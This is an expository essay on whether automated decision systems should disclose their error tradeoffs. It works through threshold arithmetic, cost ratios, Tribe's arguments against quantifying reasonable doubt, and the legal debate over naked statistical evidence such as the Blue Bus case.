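# Should AI decision systems state their error tradeoffs explicitly or leave them implicit?

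## Scores, thresholds and what it means to state a tradeoff

Organisations use automated decision systems to sort cases that are too numerous for people to examine one by one. Welfare offices use them to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and social media companies to find posts that break their rules. All of these systems lead organisations to act on some cases they should have left alone, and to leave alone some they should have acted on. An organisation can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide how many of each to accept. Often an engineer makes that decision by picking a setting or keeping the supplier's default, and nobody announces it.

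People disagree about whether the owner of a decision system should disclose its error tradeoff. Advocates of disclosure argue that people cannot contest a choice they don't know about. Opponents argue that disclosure helps cheats, and that an agency will lose the trust it needs if it says in advance how many innocent people it is prepared to accuse. Judging these arguments requires knowing exactly what would be disclosed, which takes a little arithmetic.

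### How a score becomes a decision

Most of these systems give each case a score, a number that often estimates how likely the case is to meet some criterion, such as being fraudulent. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the usual decision rule, which is to act if the score is at or above a threshold and not to act otherwise. A false positive is a case that the system acts on but that does not meet the criterion, such as an honest claim flagged as fraud. A false negative is a case that meets the criterion but that the system does not act on.

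No threshold removes both errors, because some honest claimants have odd records and score high, while some careful fraudsters score low. Lowering the threshold catches more fraudsters but also flags more honest people. MacIver's blog post *There's no single error rate* illustrates the extremes with a car inspector, who can avoid ever passing an unsafe car by rejecting every car, or avoid ever rejecting a safe one by passing every car. Reducing both errors at once takes a better score, built on better evidence, rather than a different threshold on the same score.

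Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that truly meet the criterion, is 5%. The office can run its fraud detector with a lower threshold (setting A) or a higher one (setting B).

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 400 | 250 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 100 | 250 |
| Honest claimants flagged (false positives) | 950 | 190 |
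| Share of frauds missed | 20% | 50% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 70% | 43% |

A system's error profile consists of the rates at which it misses true cases and flags false ones, overall and for each group of people. Setting A catches 150 more frauds than setting B but flags 760 more honest claimants, or about five for each extra fraud caught (760/150). An office that prefers A therefore treats one missed fraud as at least as bad as about five wrongful flags, and one that prefers B treats it as no worse than that, even if nobody in the office has thought about the comparison.

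A cost ratio is the number of errors of one kind that someone judges as bad as one error of the other kind. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains it as an exchange rate, where calling a false negative four times as bad as a false positive means being willing to accept four false positives to avoid one false negative. A tradeoff is explicit when the owner has stated it in some form, and implicit when the owner or an official makes it in practice without anyone stating it.

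Choosing the most accurate setting still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Setting A makes 1,050 errors in all, setting B makes 440, and flagging nobody would make 500, so B is the most accurate and A is less accurate than having no detector. But Flores and colleagues show that maximising accuracy amounts to assuming that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed for 2024.

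The number of honest claimants flagged for each extra fraud caught also depends on how common fraud is. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and both settings kept the same error rates, moving from B to A would catch 30 more frauds and flag 792 more honest claimants, about 26 for each extra fraud. An office that kept setting A would then be treating a missed fraud as far worse, relative to a wrongly flagged claimant, than it did before, even though its software had not changed.

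### The threshold that fits a cost ratio

Choosing between two settings only puts a bound on the cost ratio. If the threshold can move freely, there is one best threshold for each cost ratio. Elkan (2001) set out the rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Legal scholars had been applying the same decision theory to trials since the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

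Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and p for the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging the claim does harm only if the claim is honest, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through does harm only if it is fraudulent, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than letting the claim through when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

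The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed fraud is five times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. This is consistent with the table, where 150 of the 910 extra claims that setting A flags are frauds, or 16.5%. Flagging those claims makes sense only to someone whose threshold is about that low. If a wrongful flag is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and in the reverse case it is about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, a common default in software. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this default as a convention without a clear principle behind it. Panels that write clinical guidelines generally choose a different threshold.

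The formula assumes a calibrated score, meaning that about 20 in every 100 claims scored at 20% turn out to be fraudulent. Real systems often produce scores that rank cases roughly correctly but aren't calibrated. The owner can still look for the best threshold by testing different values on cases whose true status is known, but that threshold can't be read directly as a probability.

The formula also sets the cost of correct decisions at zero, although investigating a real fraud takes staff time and catching it may recover money. Elkan's general version handles this by replacing each error's cost with the difference between that cost and the cost of the correct decision in the same case. The assumption that all errors of one kind are equally bad is harder to fix. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients differ greatly in how they weigh the side effects of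 needless treatment against a missed diagnosis. A wrongly stopped payment likewise does more harm to a claimant with no savings.

Finally, the formula treats each case separately, which assumes the office can investigate any number of claims. If the office has staff for only 440 investigations, it will investigate the 440 claims with the highest scores, which is setting B, and the staffing budget will have set the tradeoff.

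### Why a threshold does not fix the ratio of errors

Writers on criminal law usually trace the ten-to-one figure to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many writers have turned this maxim into a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a court finds against someone. At ten to one, jurors should convict when they are at least 91% sure of guilt. Courts that follow this rule won't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict.

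Treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal implies a conviction threshold of about 91%, but courts that use this threshold need not free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) showed that the threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty to begin with. Imagine two courts that each try 1,000 people, judge the probabilities correctly and convict at 91% or above. One court hears mostly strong cases: 900 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 100 are 10% likely. It convicts 45 innocent people and frees 10 guilty ones. The other hears mostly weak cases, with 100 defendants at 95% and 900 at 60%. It convicts 5 innocent people and frees 540 guilty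 ones.

DeKay defends thresholds themselves and blames the wish for a fixed ratio of errors. Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, likewise calls it ill-conceived to set the standard of proof by Blackstone's ratio, and Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, considers DeKay's argument unrefuted. The welfare example supports that argument. Setting A produces 9.5 wrongful flags for each missed fraud and setting B produces fewer than one, but the choice between them depends only on whether catching one more fraud is worth five more wrongful flags.

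The difference matters to anyone drafting a public statement, because "We count a wrongful flag as ten times as bad as a missed fraud" and "we will miss ten frauds for each wrongful flag" sound alike, but an office could keep one promise while breaking the other.

### Tradeoffs that people make without stating them

People also trade one kind of error against another, and they seldom say how. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, modelled how radiologists diagnose pneumonia and concluded that they treat a missed case as worse than a false diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists set lower thresholds for diagnosing it, which is sensible because they are more likely to miss the disease.

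Decisions can vary enormously from one official to another. TRAC (2025), a research group that compiles US immigration court records, found that one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8% over the six years to August 2025. The immigration courts have since changed a great deal. Across the country, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and in June 2026 the courts denied 94% of asylum cases (TRAC, 2026).

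Such gaps can reflect differences in caseload and skill as well as values. TRAC warns that denial rates also depend on the kinds of cases a judge hears and whether the applicants are in detention. Among the radiologists, skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. It explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the study's three authors work. To work out someone's cost ratio, an observer needs to know both what the person decided and the probability they assigned to each case, and human officials rarely record that probability.

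In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely the patient in a written case was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They then calculated the cost ratio that best fitted each model's answers over 1,248 variants of the cases. When the prompt didn't mention priorities, the ratio differed widely between models, and it also changed when the same model did more or less reasoning before answering. A hospital that installed one of these models without instructions about priorities would be adopting a cost ratio that nobody there had chosen. An outsider with access to a system's scores and decisions can use the same method to estimate a tradeoff its owner has never stated, so the owner can keep the tradeoff hidden only by controlling that access.

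Comparing people with machines also requires a choice about how to weigh false positives against false negatives. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges' bail decisions with a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. When the outcome is failure to return to court, the analysis favours the judges if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the judges' advantage is no longer clear.

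### What an owner can state, and to whom

An owner who decides to be explicit still has to choose what to disclose. A threshold is the easiest thing to publish, but it can be the least informative. If an office says it investigates every claim that scores 70 or more, readers who don't know what 70 means learn nothing about its priorities. They could learn those priorities if the office stated the threshold as a fraud probability, such as 17%, and the score was calibrated.

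A cost ratio states the value judgement directly, so people can argue with it. In the German credit data, a well-known test set for machine learning, lending to a customer who defaults counts as five times as costly as refusing a customer who would have repaid. Because these figures were explicit, Elkan could object to the bookkeeping behind them, since refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. A cost ratio does not show how many people will suffer each error, for the reasons DeKay gave.

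That information is in the error profile, which can also show whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. But the owner may not know the error profile. As MacIver points out, a manufacturer learns that an unsafe car passed inspection when the car breaks down, but never learns that a scrapped car would have been fine. A welfare office has the opposite problem. Its investigators find out which flags were wrong, but they don't find the frauds among unflagged claims unless someone audits a sample of those too.

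Owners can also rank the errors in words, as in "we would rather pay some false claims than stop an honest person's money". Many thresholds fit a statement like this, so it is hard to hold anyone to it, but owners can include their reasons in it, which they can't do with a number alone.

Different audiences need different information about a system's errors. A claimant flagged under setting A would gain most from learning that seven in ten flags are wrong, which is a good reason to appeal. An overseer such as an auditor or a court needs the error profile, the cost ratio and enough of the underlying data to check both. The general public may want only the ranking and its justification, and anything made public also reaches people who would change their behaviour or data to get a result they do not deserve. An owner can therefore tell an auditor the exact threshold and tell the public only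 the error profile.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Arguments about disclosure often appeal to legitimacy, which has two meanings. Normative legitimacy means that a decision-maker has the right to decide in this way, while perceived legitimacy means that the people affected accept the decision or the decision-maker as rightful. Their acceptance may depend heavily on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its outcome.

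Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse two meanings of legitimacy, public acceptance and the right to decide, and that the two are likely to differ widely in this field. People stop questioning systems they deal with every day, data and computation seem objective, and many systems are proprietary, so the public has little information by which to judge them. They note that Volkswagen and Enron were considered upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. A survey showing that claimants are content with setting A would therefore not establish that the office was entitled to choose it. Neither would publishing the setting, if the law left the choice to parliament or if a contractor had made it. Stone and Mittelstadt are particularly concerned with contractors, because automation can hand policy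 decisions to outside firms that nobody authorised to make them.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a court, a journalist or an audit office. On this definition, transparency gives a forum information it can use, but is not itself accountability. A welfare office that posts its cost ratio on a website is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody has the standing to demand an explanation. The office could also be accountable without being transparent to the public, if it had to defend an unpublished ratio to auditors who could have it changed.

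## Whether to put a number on reasonable doubt

American judges have long told jurors in criminal trials to convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but they rarely say how much doubt is reasonable. In the late 1960s a few legal scholars tried to work out this threshold with decision theory. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, replied that courts do better to leave it unstated. His article is the oldest full argument for leaving an error tradeoff implicit.

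### Decision theory comes to the trial

John Kaplan (1968), in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, derived the conviction threshold from the harm each error does, using the same formula that sets a fraud detector's threshold from the relative costs of its errors. But he did not want judges to tell jurors the result. MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law course notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, give his reasons. He thought that telling jurors to convict whenever guilt is more than 99.5% likely would be like telling them to convict one innocent person in 200. He also thought that no single number could suit every trial, because the harms vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

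Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley (1970) wrote about the evidence rather than the threshold in *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their article among the first systematic attempts to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to trials. In one of their examples, the killer's palm print matches the defendant's, and one innocent person in 1,000 would match by chance. A juror already thinks the defendant is 25% likely to be guilty because he had quarrelled with the victim. Among 1,000 defendants who were each 25% likely to be guilty, about 250 would be guilty and match, and an average of 0.75 of the 750 innocent defendants would match by chance. The probability of guilt after the match is therefore 250/250.75, or 99.7%. A juror who had started at 1% would end at 91%.

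Either juror ends up with an explicit figure for the remaining doubt and has to decide whether it is small enough. Tribe objected most to having jurors make that decision.

### The quantification of sacrifice

Some of Tribe's objections are about miscalculation. He imagined a fifteen-minute robbery between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. The accused was seen in a car half a mile away at 3:10 and again at 3:20. Each sighting alone makes him look more suspicious, but together they clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have done it. A juror who fed the sightings into Bayes' theorem one after the other would miss this.

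Scholars also disagreed about how jurors would misjudge statistics. Thompson and Schumann (1987) report that Tribe feared jurors would give them too much weight, while Finkelstein and Fairley expected jurors to give them too little. Saks and Kidd (1980) agreed with Finkelstein and Fairley in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*. Expert witnesses could correct many such mistakes, but Tribe presented his arguments about candour as independent of his arguments about calculation.

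Tribe began with the presumption of innocence. A juror who uses Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability of guilt, and a realistic one would reflect that police and prosecutors have already singled out the defendant. Tribe accepted that jurors may well suspect many defendants are guilty. But he understood the presumption as a commitment to treat the accused as innocent until the jury has heard the defence, and he thought jurors could not keep that commitment while estimating the probability of guilt. He denied that this meant concealing any fact: "one need not say everything all at once in order to be truthful."

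Tribe's argument about the verdict, which he headed "The Quantification of Sacrifice", bears most directly on stated tradeoffs. Any method that turns all the evidence into a probability leaves the juror with a number below 100%. If jurors convict at 95%, they have openly accepted a 1-in-20 chance that the defendant is innocent. In Tribe's view, they are telling the defendant that they would rather run that risk than reduce it by demanding more proof. He suspected that convicting anyone on those terms might be immoral in itself, but he claimed only that a criminal justice system gains something if it can avoid telling defendants this. He limited the claim to criminal trials, perhaps only serious ones.

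Tribe distinguished tolerating errors from aiming at a rate of error, in answer to the objection that every court convicts some innocent people and everyone knows it. A society can put up with a system in which juries convict perhaps one innocent defendant in a hundred while trying to make as few mistakes as possible. He thought that instructing juries to aim at a 1% rate of mistaken convictions, or even 0.1%, would be vastly different.

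Tribe also worried that people who saw juries convict despite a stated doubt might conclude that sacrificing innocent people is not terribly serious. They might become too ready to tolerate the sacrifice of others and less confident of their own safety from wrongful conviction. He drew on Guido Calabresi, who had argued that a society is harmed more by choosing deaths deliberately than by letting markets produce the same deaths. Tribe offered no evidence that the public would react to jury verdicts in this way, though surveys and experiments could test it.

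### A concession that fits automated systems

Tribe then conceded that if courts did punish people despite a recognised and measured doubt, candour about it "might have great value". It could create pressure for useful reforms and would probably be worthwhile in itself, though he added in a note that even then he would find it hard to ignore the danger of callousness. His defence of silence therefore depends on the factual claim that courts do not work this way. Judges tell jurors to resolve any reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour, whatever its size, and many jurors who convict would describe themselves as completely sure, or as sure as possible.

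That claim is questionable even for trials. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, point out that the standard began as a relaxation of an older rule that any doubt was enough to acquit, although historians dispute parts of that account. When researchers have asked judges to express the standard as a percentage, a common answer has been about 90% certainty, which leaves a one in ten doubt.

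An automated threshold meets the condition much more clearly. If the welfare office with the 17% threshold has calibrated scores, it knowingly flags some claims that are 83% likely to be honest. The office has that doubt on file as a number, and nobody there has to feel sure. Whoever set the threshold also chose in advance how much error to accept, which Tribe thought no judge should ask a jury to do.

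The office could reply that a flag is not a punishment. That is fair if it keeps paying claimants while it investigates, but much less fair if it stops their payments first. The office could also reply that its scores are not calibrated, so nobody has measured the doubt. But then it can offer even less assurance than an office that knows its doubt exactly, and it could measure the doubt by checking how past flags turned out.

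A more serious objection is that an official may make the final decision. A caseworker who reads the whole file and becomes convinced of the fraud is much like a juror, and the threshold has only determined which files she reads. But if caseworkers approve nearly every flag, their decisions are about as uncertain as the scores. Nor can anyone be as sure of a prediction as a juror can be of guilt. A judge may be sure that a defendant committed a robbery but can't be sure that he will commit another, so a judge who detains him because of a risk score accepts some chance of being wrong.

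Leaving the threshold unstated also achieves less outside the courtroom. Judges say aloud in every criminal trial that the state will not punish anyone until a jury is as certain as it can reasonably be, and Tribe wanted to protect that message. An office that keeps its threshold in a configuration file sends no such message. Tribe accepted that accuracy might deserve more weight than ritual in some highly technical disputes, where public understanding matters little.

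### From one defendant to a rule for thousands

Tribe was more hopeful about using mathematics to design rules for all trials, which he treated as a separate question. He first worked through a model proposed by Kaplan and another legal scholar, Alan Cullison. Suppose a juror assigns a value of 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent person, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty person, and 0 to convicting an innocent person. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected value of p, and acquitting has an expected value of p/2 + 2(1 − p)/3. Convicting has the higher expected value when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

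Tribe doubted that anyone could fix these values in advance. Lynching an innocent man is worse than mistakenly convicting him after a fair trial, and convicting an innocent man is worse if the jury thought him only 57% likely to be guilty than if his guilt seemed virtually certain. If the harm of an error depends on how likely guilt seemed, there may be no single threshold above which conviction is always better. Tribe also thought that jurors should not weigh the value of convicting a particular defendant. He thought lawmakers should instead set the standard for the whole system, which would require facts that the model leaves out, such as how many innocent people prosecutors bring to trial.

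This comes close to asking for an error profile, and Tribe sketched how a lawmaker might use one. Research would show which combinations of results the courts could achieve, and the lawmaker would choose one, perhaps convicting 80% of guilty defendants and 1.2% of innocent ones. Tribe found this more enlightening than Kaplan's model but still far from satisfactory. He thought lawmakers would give too much weight to things they can count, such as crimes, and too little to things they can't, such as the fear of false conviction. He also considered a community that could convict 500 of every 1,000 guilty defendants and 6 of every 1,000 innocent ones, but openly chose to convict 800 and 12 instead. He thought it would struggle to go on insisting that nobody may deliberately sacrifice the rights of innocent people. Yet if equal numbers of guilty and innocent people stood trial, this choice would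 convict 50 more guilty people for each extra innocent one, so someone who held to Blackstone's ten to one would make it too.

Tribe acknowledged in a note that the problem is less serious for a rule than for a verdict, because taking a calculated risk with one named defendant is more dramatic and people may see it as a lack of respect for him as a person. A published threshold for thousands of benefit claims is this kind of rule. Claimants can learn from it that the office accepts some errors, but not the odds that the office is wronging any one of them. A letter giving a flagged claimant the probability that he committed fraud comes nearer to what Tribe feared. But Tribe was also inclined to let defendants introduce statistics to raise a doubt about their guilt, and a claimant who wants to cite the system's error rate in his appeal is in a similar position.

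Another of Tribe's reservations does not apply to AI decision systems. He valued standards that are vague enough for people to agree on and to reinterpret as their needs change. Jurors can apply a vague standard, but a software threshold must have a specific value, so someone has to choose one whether or not the public hears about it.

Tribe also asked who would bear the errors. He suspected that lawmakers answer mainly to people whose wealth or status protects them from false conviction, and would therefore put others at more risk than they would accept for themselves. Jurors are more likely to come from the groups that a lax standard would harm, which Tribe saw as a possible reason to leave the standard partly to them, as long as nobody made that discretion explicit. A contractor who sets a fraud threshold is seldom among the people it will flag, and claimants have no jury to protect them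 from it. The same suspicion is therefore a reason to let outsiders examine the contractor's choice.

### Verdicts as statements about what happened

Tribe also feared that mathematics would lead to convictions that ordinary people could not understand. Few people would guess that three independent pieces of evidence, each of which would raise a 1% suspicion to 10%, together raise it to more than 93%. Charles Nesson made public acceptance central to his account of proof in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985). He argued that courts want people to take a verdict as a statement about what happened rather than a report on the strength of the evidence. People who hear that a man was punished because he committed a robbery learn not to commit robberies. If they hear that he was punished because the evidence reached a certain level, the lesson is partly about evidence, and every verdict with a probability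 attached would teach that lesson.

Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, discusses Nesson's example, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard take part in killing a guard. With no other evidence, each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but many people would refuse to convict any of them. Shaviro suggests that the starkly numerical form of the evidence may be part of the reason.

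Nesson's argument is about perceived legitimacy. A court that doesn't state its doubts may win more acceptance than one that does, even if it convicts just as many innocent people. The argument also fits automated flags poorly. A fraud flag is a report on the evidence, and the claimant is safer if caseworkers treat it as one.

### An undefined standard

The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the vagueness that Tribe defended. Dei Vecchi's *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* lists the explanations of the standard that Laudan collected from American judges and jurists. Some compared it to the confidence people want before making important decisions in their own lives. Others spoke of an abiding conviction of guilt, of high probability, or of a doubt for which a juror could give a reason, and some held that the phrase needs no explanation. Laudan called the standard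 "abysmally unclear" to the people who have to apply it, and noted that courts had found fault with all these definitions. He mainly objected that they describe a juror's state of mind. A juror can feel certain on poor evidence, so Laudan wanted a standard that specifies how strong the evidence must be.

Laudan also thought the reasonable-doubt standard frees too many guilty people. Findley (2018) sets out his calculation in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*. Laudan estimated that a guilty person whom a jury acquits of a violent crime goes on to commit 1.2 more. He counted 2.2 harms for a wrongful conviction, one to the innocent person and 1.2 from the real offender, who remains free. That makes a wrongful conviction a little less than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which corresponds to requiring about a 65% probability of guilt to convict. Laudan proposed trying repeat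 offenders under the lower standard of "clear and convincing" evidence.

Laudan's ratio equates the harm to a wrongly convicted person, however long the sentence, with that of a single violent crime. Findley objects that nobody knows how many guilty people juries acquit, that judges do define reasonable doubt in their standard instructions, and that "clear and convincing" is no clearer. He thinks the standard expresses a value, that the state must be very sure before it takes away someone's liberty, and he doesn't think jurors turn it into a probability. Dei Vecchi finds Laudan's two complaints hard to reconcile, since a standard with no definite content can't be too strict.

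The complaint about vagueness is more convincing than the numbers. Tribe wrote as if all jurors who convict are aiming at certainty. But if jurors understand "reasonable doubt" differently from one another, two defendants with the same evidence against them may face different thresholds, and neither they nor an appeal court can tell. Pi and colleagues consider this a flaw in every criminal trial.

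### Percentages, ratios and the courts

Pi and colleagues would give jurors a percentage calculated from what judges have already said. American judges often repeat maxims like Blackstone's, and they interpret each one as a statement of how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. This method gives about 90% for California and Michigan, 83% for Arkansas, where the courts spoke of "several" guilty people going free, and 98% for Idaho, where they spoke of "many". But it gives 50% for at least a dozen states, including Illinois and Minnesota, because their courts have not said how much worse a false conviction is. Pi and colleagues label these figures lower bounds. A juror who convicted at anything over 50% would be applying the standard for an ordinary civil suit, so the method can't supply a usable instruction in those states.

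Pi and colleagues are more persuasive when they answer Tribe. Jurors start with some suspicion whether or not anyone asks them to state it as a number. A judge could also give jurors a numerical standard while keeping statistical evidence out of the trial. Mock jurors have convicted less often when the criminal standard was given as a percentage, so few defendants would mind the indignity of an openly stated error rate. If real jurors behave the same way, avoiding a number for the sake of Tribe's symbolism leads to the conviction of some defendants who would otherwise go free.

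Erik Lillquist defends the vague wording. He argues, as Kaplan did, that the right threshold differs from case to case, and says a loose phrase lets jurors adjust it. Pi and colleagues reply that mock jurors disagree widely about the threshold even when judging the same case, which is not what one would expect if they were adjusting it to the facts.

American judges have accepted the reasoning behind putting a number on reasonable doubt, but they have not adopted one. In *In re Winship* (1970) the Supreme Court made proof beyond a reasonable doubt a constitutional requirement. Justice Harlan's separate opinion explained the standard by comparing the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one. As Tribe notes, Harlan credited Kaplan with the analysis, but he did not propose a figure. Judge Weinstein discussed figures in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), writing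 that Blackstone would have put the standard at somewhat more than 90%, but this was in an opinion, not a jury instruction.

Defence lawyers have sometimes asked judges to tell the jury that it is better for a given number of guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. According to Pi and colleagues, the courts have always refused. Indiana's highest court approved such a refusal in 1887. Idaho's highest court called a version with fifty guilty people a "heresy" in 1897. In 1911 the Idaho court described a version with 99 as correct in the abstract, but saw no error in keeping it from the jury. A Nevada trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the concept is inherently qualitative.

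Definitions in words have not worked much better. The Supreme Court remarked in *Holland v. United States* (1954) that explaining "reasonable doubt" does not usually make it clearer to jurors, and several federal appeals courts discourage trial judges from trying. In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected an instruction that used the phrases "moral certainty" and "grave uncertainty". Four years later, in *Victor v. Nebraska*, it decided that such wording invalidates an instruction only if the instruction as a whole allows conviction on less proof than the Constitution requires. Justice Ginsburg recommended telling jurors to convict if they are "firmly convinced" of guilt, but, as Pi and colleagues complain, this leaves jurors to work out how firmly convinced they must be.

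## Why courts resist purely statistical evidence

Courts are wary of numbers in the evidence as well as in the standard of proof. They seldom hold anyone liable on naked statistical evidence, which describes a group or a frequency but nothing specific to the person accused or sued. Many automated scores look like such evidence because they estimate how often people with similar records have met some criterion. If courts are right to refuse it, an office that penalises people for a high score may wrong them whatever threshold it uses, even if it publishes that threshold.

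### The gatecrasher and the Blue Bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the best-known example in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets and no witnesses. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. In an ordinary civil suit, a plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet few people think the organisers should win. Cohen added that if they could win against one spectator, they could presumably win against all of them and collect 1,000 admissions, although 499 people had already paid (quoted in *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, 2015).

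If admission cost $10, the 501 spectators who didn't pay left the organisers $5,010 short. Winning suits against all 1,000 spectators would bring in $10,000, including $4,990 from the 499 who had paid. Upholding every claim would produce 499 mistakes, while rejecting every claim would produce 501, so someone who only counted errors would side with the organisers. Richard Eggleston did, because he thought refusing a remedy to a plaintiff with the odds in his favour was at least as unjust as making people who had paid pay again. Glanville Williams thought plaintiffs should have to produce evidence tied to the particular defendant. If they couldn't, he suggested scaling damages to the probability. Each spectator would then pay $5.01, so the organisers would recover their loss, but nearly half the money would come from people who owed nothing.

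David Kaye questioned the 50.1% figure. If the organisers would probably have found more evidence against a real gatecrasher, their failure to produce any suggests that this spectator paid, and even a slight reduction brings the probability below one half. That may settle the rodeo case, but not cases where the probability starts much higher. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss an event where only ten of the 1,000 people bought tickets. Each person there is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, and convicting one of them on that basis still seems wrong.

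The Blue Bus case compares statistics with ordinary evidence. A bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily accept her testimony. Now suppose nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of a mistake is still 30%, yet courts typically refuse to find the company liable.

The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that liability could not rest on "mathematical chances", as *The Case for Sensitivity* recounts. The plaintiff had shown that the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line on the street where the accident happened, but she had offered no statistics. Courts have not been entirely consistent. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeals court sided with a plaintiff whose main evidence was that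 Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks that carried its logo.

### How mock jurors react

In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells turned the Blue Bus case into a series of experiments, which Tripp (2010) describes in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*. Participants read that a bus had killed a woman's dog on a road that only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic. Others learned that an attendant at a weigh station, ten minutes' drive away, had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time. Both groups gave about the same probability, well above 50%, that a blue bus had killed the dog. But few of the participants who read about the traffic found the company liable, while those who read about the log were far more likely to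 do so.

Shaviro doubted that the numerical form of statistical evidence could justify treating it differently from an eyewitness's testimony. Wells's experiment suggests that this form doesn't fully explain people's reluctance to rely on such evidence. Participants knew that the log was wrong 20% of the time, but they were much less reluctant to rely on it than on the traffic figures. People will sometimes act on evidence with a stated error rate, so an owner who publishes an AI system's error rate need not expect them to reject the system for that reason alone.

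*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) studied the effect further. In one version, a computer program concluded that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, and participants accepted this as readily as a human witness's conclusion, so they were not simply refusing to trust a machine. The best-supported explanation was that people hesitate to find against a defendant they can easily imagine is innocent, but measures of what participants imagined accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

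The reluctance may also extend beyond statistics. *Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) reports four experiments in which people were less willing to impose liability based on indirect evidence, even after accounting for whether the evidence was statistical and how probable they thought the claim was. The paper attributes this to a general bias against basing liability on inferences. If so, some of the resistance to automated scores may be resistance to inference of any kind. Such experiments can show what mock jurors accept, usually in a minor civil case, but not whether the jurors are right. Philosophers have tried to answer that question by looking for something that the traffic figures lack.

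### What the statistics might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that purely statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the event. In her example, a cab causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. But the company's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson accepted statistics that do have a causal connection. If the racial composition of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, a rejected applicant can use the figures as evidence, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection.

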